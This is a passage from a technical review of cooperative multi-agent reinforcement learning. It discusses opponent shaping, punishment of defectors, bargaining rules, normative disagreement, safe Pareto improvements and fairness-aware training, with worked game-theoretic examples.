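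The simulator's original settings did not produce a dilemma. Selfish agents ended up with about the same total wealth as agents with strong incentives to protect the climate. Duque and colleagues proved for a simplified version that a dilemma arises only if the effectiveness of spending lies within a certain range. Below that range, spending isn't worthwhile even for the group, and above it, selfish companies spend voluntarily. The team then made spending 70 times as effective in the full simulator, after which selfish and climate-conscious agents clearly behaved differently.

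With this change, agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached a higher total wealth than any agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, including those with climate incentives. They also distributed capital more evenly among the companies. Another experiment increased the number of agents while keeping the initial capital the same. Agents trained on summed rewards stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment kept finding it with up to ten agents. Duque and colleagues suggest that summed rewards fail because, with more agents, it becomes too hard to tell which agent's action produced the total reward.

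Whether the method overcame free-riding is less clear. The selfish companies spent more on climate protection than those trained with Advantage Alignment, and the final climate risk was the same, whereas in a social dilemma selfish companies would be expected to spend too little. The companies trained with Advantage Alignment spent money only when the risk was rising, and they shared the expense. Their advantage may therefore come mostly from better timing and coordination.

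### Shaping or a reward for helping others?

In the same study, Duque and colleagues offer an explanation of why Advantage Alignment works so well, and it raises doubts about whether shaping is responsible. Let b be the average of the first sum in the formula, the one that measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent. The shaping term then splits into two parts:

- βγb · Σ Aʲ_t rewards the agent for helping its co-players, whatever they did before.
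- βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) Aⁱ_k − b) · Σ Aʲ_t rewards it for helping them if things have gone better than usual, and for harming them if things have gone worse.

Only the second part is reciprocity. The first is a changed preference, like the weight w on a co-player's reward discussed earlier. If βγb equals 1, the first part is equivalent to training on the sum of everyone's rewards.

If the agent estimated its returns perfectly, b would be zero. But the network that makes these estimates learns from past behaviour, so it lags while the agents improve. Returns are then consistently higher than estimated, which makes b positive. Duque and colleagues argue that this gives agents a bias towards cooperation early in training and keeps them away from bad equilibria. The bias disappears once the estimates catch up.

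Training on summed rewards did badly in both Commons Harvest and the investment game, which shows that Advantage Alignment does more than add up rewards. It doesn't show that reciprocity makes the difference, because a reward for helping others could still be enough. A small bonus for helping others may work better than training on the full team reward, as partial reward exchange did for Willis and colleagues. A bonus that fades during training might work better still.

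The two studies also trained their agents in self-play. In the investment game, one network controlled all the companies and another all the investors. Duque and colleagues found that this made Advantage Alignment more stable but proximal policy optimisation worse, so they compared the better version of each. This is a reasonable way to compare performance, but it means no company had to influence a separately trained one. As the illustration shows, shaping is much easier when everyone reciprocates than when one agent has to teach several naive learners.

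### Fining individual defectors

If reciprocity fails in groups because it punishes everyone, agents need a way to punish only the defector. A shaper can do this if it can fine individual players. As in the two-player contract, a fine of more than 1 point is enough to deter defection in the running game, however many players there are.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave agents this ability. Each agent uses a procedure with three steps:

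1. It trains a neural network to predict which actions by a given co-player would reduce its own reward the most. It counts an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely.
2. If it decides to punish, it sets the fine in proportion to how harmful the network considers the action. The full fine takes δ points from the defector and c points from the punisher, and smaller fines reduce both amounts by the same proportion.
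3. It keeps track of whether the co-player's defections have become less frequent. The more often its punishment has failed to reduce them, the less likely it is to punish that co-player again.

Tang and colleagues analysed a public goods game in which each of five players can contribute 1 point, and the game triples the pool and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 points of its own contribution, a net loss of 0.4. If all four co-players fine a defector δ points each, cooperation is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, groups reached full cooperation for every tested c up to 1.4 when δ was at least 0.3, but only for c up to 0.4 when δ was 0.2.

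Tests of the method also covered four grid-world games, each run with five random seeds. The baselines included LOLA agents that could choose punishment as an ordinary action.

| Game | Players | Result with adaptive punishment | Result with LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Agents quickly left each other's coins alone | Agents still took some of each other's coins |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Agents cleared all the snow | Agents learned more slowly |
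| Stag Hunt | 4 | Agents hunted stags together | Agents hunted hares alone |
| Foraging | 12 | Agents stopped picking berries whose harvest damages the shared supply | Some agents kept picking them |

Identifying the defector correctly was essential. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained prediction network with a random one, the collective reward in Foraging fell from 439 to 61. Removing the third step hardly affected the reward when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The step did matter against programs that always defect, because agents without it kept giving up reward to punish them, which achieved nothing.

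However, the procedure decides whether these agents punish, and their learned policies control only their other actions. This removes a second free-rider problem. In the five-player running game, suppose each player fines every defector 0.4 points. Four fines add up to 1.6 points, but three are still enough to deter defection. Because punishing also lowers the punisher's own score, a selfish player would stop and leave it to the others, and if two players did so, the remaining fines would be too small. A developer who wanted its agent to earn as much as possible would therefore have a reason to turn the procedure off.

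A lone shaper may still find punishment worthwhile. In the running example, if the shaper loses 1.1 points per fine and the learner starts cooperating after a few rounds, the shaper gains 2 points in every later round. The problem arises when several players could punish the learner and each prefers to wait for another to do it.

The rewards that Tang and colleagues report for the grid-world games leave out fines and the expense of imposing them. This makes little difference once everyone cooperates, but it hides what the group loses before then. The method also works only where agents can fine each other and see who did what. In the grid-world games, an agent could punish only players within its view.

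### An experiment to separate the explanations

Newer shaping methods have not settled the question, because researchers have mostly tested them with two players. For example, Weis and colleagues trained their agents against fixed programs, each defined by 5 random probabilities of cooperating. With five players, each program would need 33 probabilities, so random programs would cover the possible strategies much more thinly.

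In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used only two-player games. Their method, DUOS, trains a network that updates an agent's policy after each match. Once trained, the network needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs, whereas LOLA and Advantage Alignment need information about the co-player at every update. This would help greatly in a large group, where an agent would otherwise have to model every co-player. DUOS ranked first on average in a tournament against other shaping methods. But when two DUOS agents met during training, the researchers credited each with the average of both agents' returns, so the cooperation between them may come partly from a reward for helping others.

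An experiment could separate the two explanations by splitting the shaping term of Advantage Alignment into its parts. Researchers would train four versions in the extended running game and in Commons Harvest, with groups of two to ten:

| Version | Does the agent reciprocate? | Does it get a general bonus for helping others? |
|---|---|---|
| Full shaping term | Yes | Yes |
| Past results taken from a different group's game | No | Yes |
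| Past results minus their average | Yes | No |
| No shaping term | No | No |

In the second version, the agent gets the same average bonus as in the full version, but the bonus no longer depends on what its co-players did. A reward for helping others explains the results if the agent cooperates as much in this version as in the full one, whereas opponent shaping explains them if the agent cooperates only in the versions where it reciprocates.

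Every agent should have its own network and learn only from its own games. The researchers should also vary the number of shapers in each group, since the illustration predicts that a lone shaper will fail where several succeed. They should report each agent's reward in every training run, including any fines, because a high total can hide exploitation and a single good run can hide failures in other runs.

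Researchers could freeze the trained agents and add a new selfish learner. In a five-player game, a newcomer among four unconditional helpers would get 6 points per round by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it would learn to defect. Among four agents that reciprocate in proportion, constant defection would eventually earn it −2 points per round, so it should learn to cooperate.

Finally, the researchers could measure influence directly by replaying a game many times from the same point. One learner would cooperate in half of the replays and defect in the other half, and the researchers would compare its later rewards. In the running example, shaping gives the learner a reason to cooperate only if cooperating raises those later rewards by more than the 1 point the learner gives up.

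## Choosing among Pareto-efficient outcomes

Commitment and opponent shaping can lead agents to an efficient outcome, but efficiency does not determine how they divide the gains. In the running game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1. In the earlier worked example, the extorter gets −5/7 and its co-player gets −11/7. Both results are on the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes. Compared with mutual cooperation, the extorter gains 2/7 of a point and its co-player loses 4/7.

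### Bargaining rules

Bargaining theory offers several rules for choosing a point on the frontier. Some of them measure each player's gain from a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what the players get if they fail to agree. If V₁ and V₂ are the players' returns, three common rules are:

| Rule | Choose the efficient outcome with the highest |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ |
| Egalitarian | Smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ |
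| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) · (V₂ − d₂) |

In the running game, the disagreement point is mutual defection, at (−2, −2). Mutual cooperation gives the players gains of 1 and 1 over that point, while extortion gives 9/7 and 3/7. Mutual cooperation has the largest sum, minimum and product of gains on the whole frontier, so all three rules select it.

The rules can disagree when a game is asymmetric. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a version of the couple's choice between boxing and a concert in which the options are two concerts and the payoffs are uneven:

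| | Column player chooses Bach | Column player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The disagreement point is (0, 0), because the players go to different concerts if they can't agree. The utilitarian rule chooses Bach, with a total of 5, and the egalitarian rule chooses Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2. The Nash rule chooses each concert half the time. This gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain, also chooses (3, 1.5), where each player gets three quarters of its maximum.

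The utilitarian rule depends on the units in which each player's payoffs are measured. If the column player's payoffs were three times as large, the rule would switch to Stravinsky. The Nash rule does not depend on these units but, unlike the utilitarian rule, it depends on the disagreement point. If the column player could get 1 point by staying at home, the Nash rule would choose (2, 2) instead of (3, 1.5), so a player can gain by improving its fallback.

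A rule that treats the players alike and respects Pareto efficiency can still exclude some efficient outcomes. Suppose the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the players' payoffs in the first outcome gives (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11). Such a rule would therefore not choose (1, 11).

### Cooperative agents that fail with each other

Stastny and colleagues consider developers who train their agents separately and then deploy them to deal with each other. If the developers have different ideas of fairness, their agents may fail to cooperate even though each would cooperate with a copy of itself. The researchers call this normative disagreement.

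*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, explains the problem with an example from Schelling. A buyer sends an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000 for a house. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller is already committed to $19,000. A trained policy is similar to the buyer's agent because training determines how it trades off its developer's interests against the other side's, and this can't change after deployment unless the policy allows it.

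To test the argument, the researchers compared self-play, where agents trained together play each other, with cross-play, where agents from different training runs meet. They used LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent whose cooperative policy maximises a chosen welfare function. The welfare function was either utilitarian or one that subtracted a penalty for unequal rewards, using the smoothed rewards from work on inequity aversion.

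In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents cooperated. The repeated concert game gave different results, averaged over 40 runs or pairings:

| Agents in the concert game | Row player's average | Column player's average |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
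| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA has no explicit welfare function, and its training runs produced different conventions. Some pairs always chose Bach, some always chose Stravinsky, and some alternated. Agents that had learned different conventions then failed to coordinate when paired with each other.

The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions got nothing, whichever player had which function. This can happen even when neither player is selfish. If the row player insists on Stravinsky because the payoffs are more equal, and the column player insists on Bach because the total payoff is higher, each is insisting on the concert the other prefers, but they still go to different concerts.

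Stastny and colleagues also built an asymmetric version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. The players must reach one coin together to collect it, and doing so benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the second coin. The utilitarian policy always collects the shared coin, while an inequity-averse policy sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take its own coin.

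A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent can mistake this for defection and punish it. Agents with different welfare functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 with the roles reversed, on a scale where 0 means failure and 1 is the best result by either welfare function. This is probably because the clash arises only when the disadvantaged player expects compensation that its co-player does not recognise as fair. LOLA agents provide weaker evidence in this game because nearly all of them learned similar, fairly equal policies.

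### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of acceptable welfare functions:

1. It starts with one function from the set.
2. If the co-player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its own set.
3. If the co-player seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it.

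In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing scored 0.12. Replacing its inequity-averse agent with one that accepted both functions raised the score to 0.69.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. The earlier draft describes a protocol in which both agents announce the welfare functions they accept, and chance selects one from those they have in common. If each agent either insists on the function it prefers or accepts both, the payoffs are:

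| | Column player insists on equality | Column player accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player insists on the highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row player accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, so each player wants to insist only if the other gives way.

No policy can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose the row player follows its part of an equilibrium that leads to (4, 1), while the column player follows its part of another that leads to (2, 2). The row player can't get more than 2, or it would gain by deviating from the second equilibrium. Likewise, the column player can't get more than 1, or it would gain by deviating from the first. So they get at most (2, 1), whereas two flexible agents get (3, 1.5). To do better than (2, 1), at least one of them has to give up a policy that is secure against exploitation.

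### Races to commit

The power to commit can leave both players worse off. In games like the choice between boxing and a concert, whoever commits first gets the outcome they prefer, so each player wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before learning what the other wants. If both commit to their own preference before seeing the other's choice, they get nothing, and neither can back down.

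Even without a race, the players may clash. In the Chicken table above, one equilibrium has each player insisting a third of the time. They clash in one game out of nine and average about 2.67 and 1.33 points, compared with 3 and 1.5 if both were flexible.

Making the commitments conditional does not solve the problem. One agent may promise to cooperate only on terms that lead to (4, 1), and the other only on terms that lead to (2, 2). Neither condition is met, so both carry out their fallback. The same failure can occur in the running game when players demand unequal shares, as when the two fixed extorters ended up at −2 each. Zhu and colleagues' constraint that proposals should benefit everyone does not help either, because both (4, 1) and (2, 2) satisfy it.

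### Agreeing on a welfare function in advance

Developers could avoid the clash by choosing a welfare function together before they deploy their agents. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) proposes building this agreement into the agents' learning algorithms. The aim is a learning equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing its agent's learning algorithm. This is a stronger requirement than learning to play a Nash equilibrium, because a developer might still gain by submitting an algorithm that steers learning towards a different equilibrium.

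Their construction divides time into blocks. If the co-player followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent spends the first part of the new block learning to maximise the welfare function and the rest acting on what it learned. If the co-player deviated, the agent instead learns and carries out a punishment, then returns to cooperation in the next block. Unlike grim trigger, this limited punishment is meant to deter deviation without destroying more value than necessary.

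Clifton and Riché state a theorem that these algorithms form a learning equilibrium and reach a policy pair that is at least locally optimal for the welfare function. The theorem assumes that agents can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm, that they learn both policies fast enough, and that no action has permanent consequences. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic.

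The length of the punishment also matters. In the running game, an agent that defects for a whole block gets 0 per round and then −2 per round while it is punished. If the blocks are equally long, it averages −1, the same as if it had cooperated. With a larger temptation, a single block of punishment would be too short to deter defection, and the theorem's conditions do not appear to rule out this case.

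In the experiments, agents could not check each other's algorithms directly, so they used a statistical test to judge whether the co-player's actions fitted a cooperative learner. Over ten runs of the running game with slightly noisy rewards, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate, and they defected against a naive learner. In the Coin Game, they took only coins of their own colour when they played each other. They also successfully punished a naive learner, but got very low rewards themselves. The test needed careful tuning, partly because an agent could mistake a different but equally good route to a coin for defection.

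The researchers leave the choice of welfare function to the developers. Developers may find it easier to agree before they know which of them a particular game will favour. Once they know, a developer has a reason to argue for the welfare function that suits its agent, or to misreport its agent's preferences.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on a division may still be able to make conflict less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each representative plays the original game as well as it can. The players can instead give joint instructions that change which actions the representatives may take and how they value the outcomes. The instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the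 default, even if no one can predict how the representatives will play.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both arm themselves. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can avoid this by telling their representatives to come unarmed, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

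| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed representatives act on | Countries' actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 point instead of −3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The instructions therefore raise each country's average from 0.75 points to 1. Each country's instructions must take effect only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed rival.

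The argument assumes that the representatives ignore actions that are always worse than another available action, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They must also act on the values they are given. If a representative knows that a clash is harmless and cares about that, it will demand the desert more often.

Safe improvements are not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study replacement games that keep the original structure by rescaling each player's payoffs. In the concert game, both (4, 1) and (2, 2) are efficient, so an improvement has to leave them unchanged. But a rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the players can't raise their payoffs from the clash at (0, 0).

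Payments between the players make more safe improvements possible. In the concert game, the three outcomes could become (4, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 0). The players would reach (3, 2) by going to Bach together, with the row player giving the column player 1 point. The column player still gets 1, 2 or 0, and the same is true of every safe improvement of this kind in the concert game. Only the row player benefits, so the column player has little reason to sign. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, payments substantially increased both the frequency and the size of safe improvements.

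Another approach, from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), lets programs renegotiate. They work out what they would do by default and, if the result is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both players. This guarantees an improvement for any given pair of default programs, but making a clash less harmful can change which defaults the players choose. Suppose a clash in the concert game led to (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). Insisting would then never be worse than being flexible, so both players would insist and get (2, 1). That is less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing.

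### Training agents for equal returns

A designer who trains all the agents can choose the division directly. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, do this with a method called FCGrad. Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average return, and calculates the gradient that would improve each:

- If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted sum of them.
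- If they conflict and the agent's own return is below the average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the average.
- If they conflict and its own return is above the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

For example, if the agent is behind, its update is

g_own − (g_own · g_group / ‖g_group‖²) · g_group

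Kim and Sycara prove that small enough updates never lower either objective. They also present a proof that all agents' returns converge to the same value if conflicts keep recurring, but it assumes that the adjusted gradient does not vanish. In the one-shot running game, raising an agent's probability of cooperating lowers its own payoff at a rate of 1 and raises the average at a rate of 1/2. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so the adjusted gradient is zero and the agents stay where they started, even if their payoffs are unequal.

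Larger games offer more ways to improve one objective without harming the other. Kim and Sycara tested four-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest in which some agents start closer to the apples, and a two-agent Coin Game in which 15 of 16 coins are green. The table gives Gini coefficients (lower is more equal) from experiments with four random seeds.

| Training method | Unfair Coin Game | Cleanup | Harvest |
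|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group's average return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of both gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad matched the average return of agents trained on the group's return and gave the worst-off agent a higher return than any other method did. In Harvest, it had the highest average return and the highest return for the worst-off agent. Inequity-averse agents had slightly more equal returns there, but they earned less.

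The unfair Coin Game shows how much depends on what the designer wants to equalise. With the Coin Game's usual rewards and penalties, the possible results for every 16 coins include:

| Behaviour | Green agent | Red agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both take every coin they can, and each gets half of each colour | −7 | 7 |
| Each takes only its own colour | 15 | 1 |
| Red also takes 3.5 green coins | 4.5 | 4.5 |
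| Red also takes 7 green coins | −6 | 8 |

FCGrad is designed to equalize returns, as in the third row, although this reduces the total from 16 to 9. A selfish red agent would reject that division, because it gets 7 points when both agents are greedy. If greedy play is the disagreement point, the egalitarian rule leads to the last row. Each agent gains 1 point from that agreement, but the green agent still ends up with −6.
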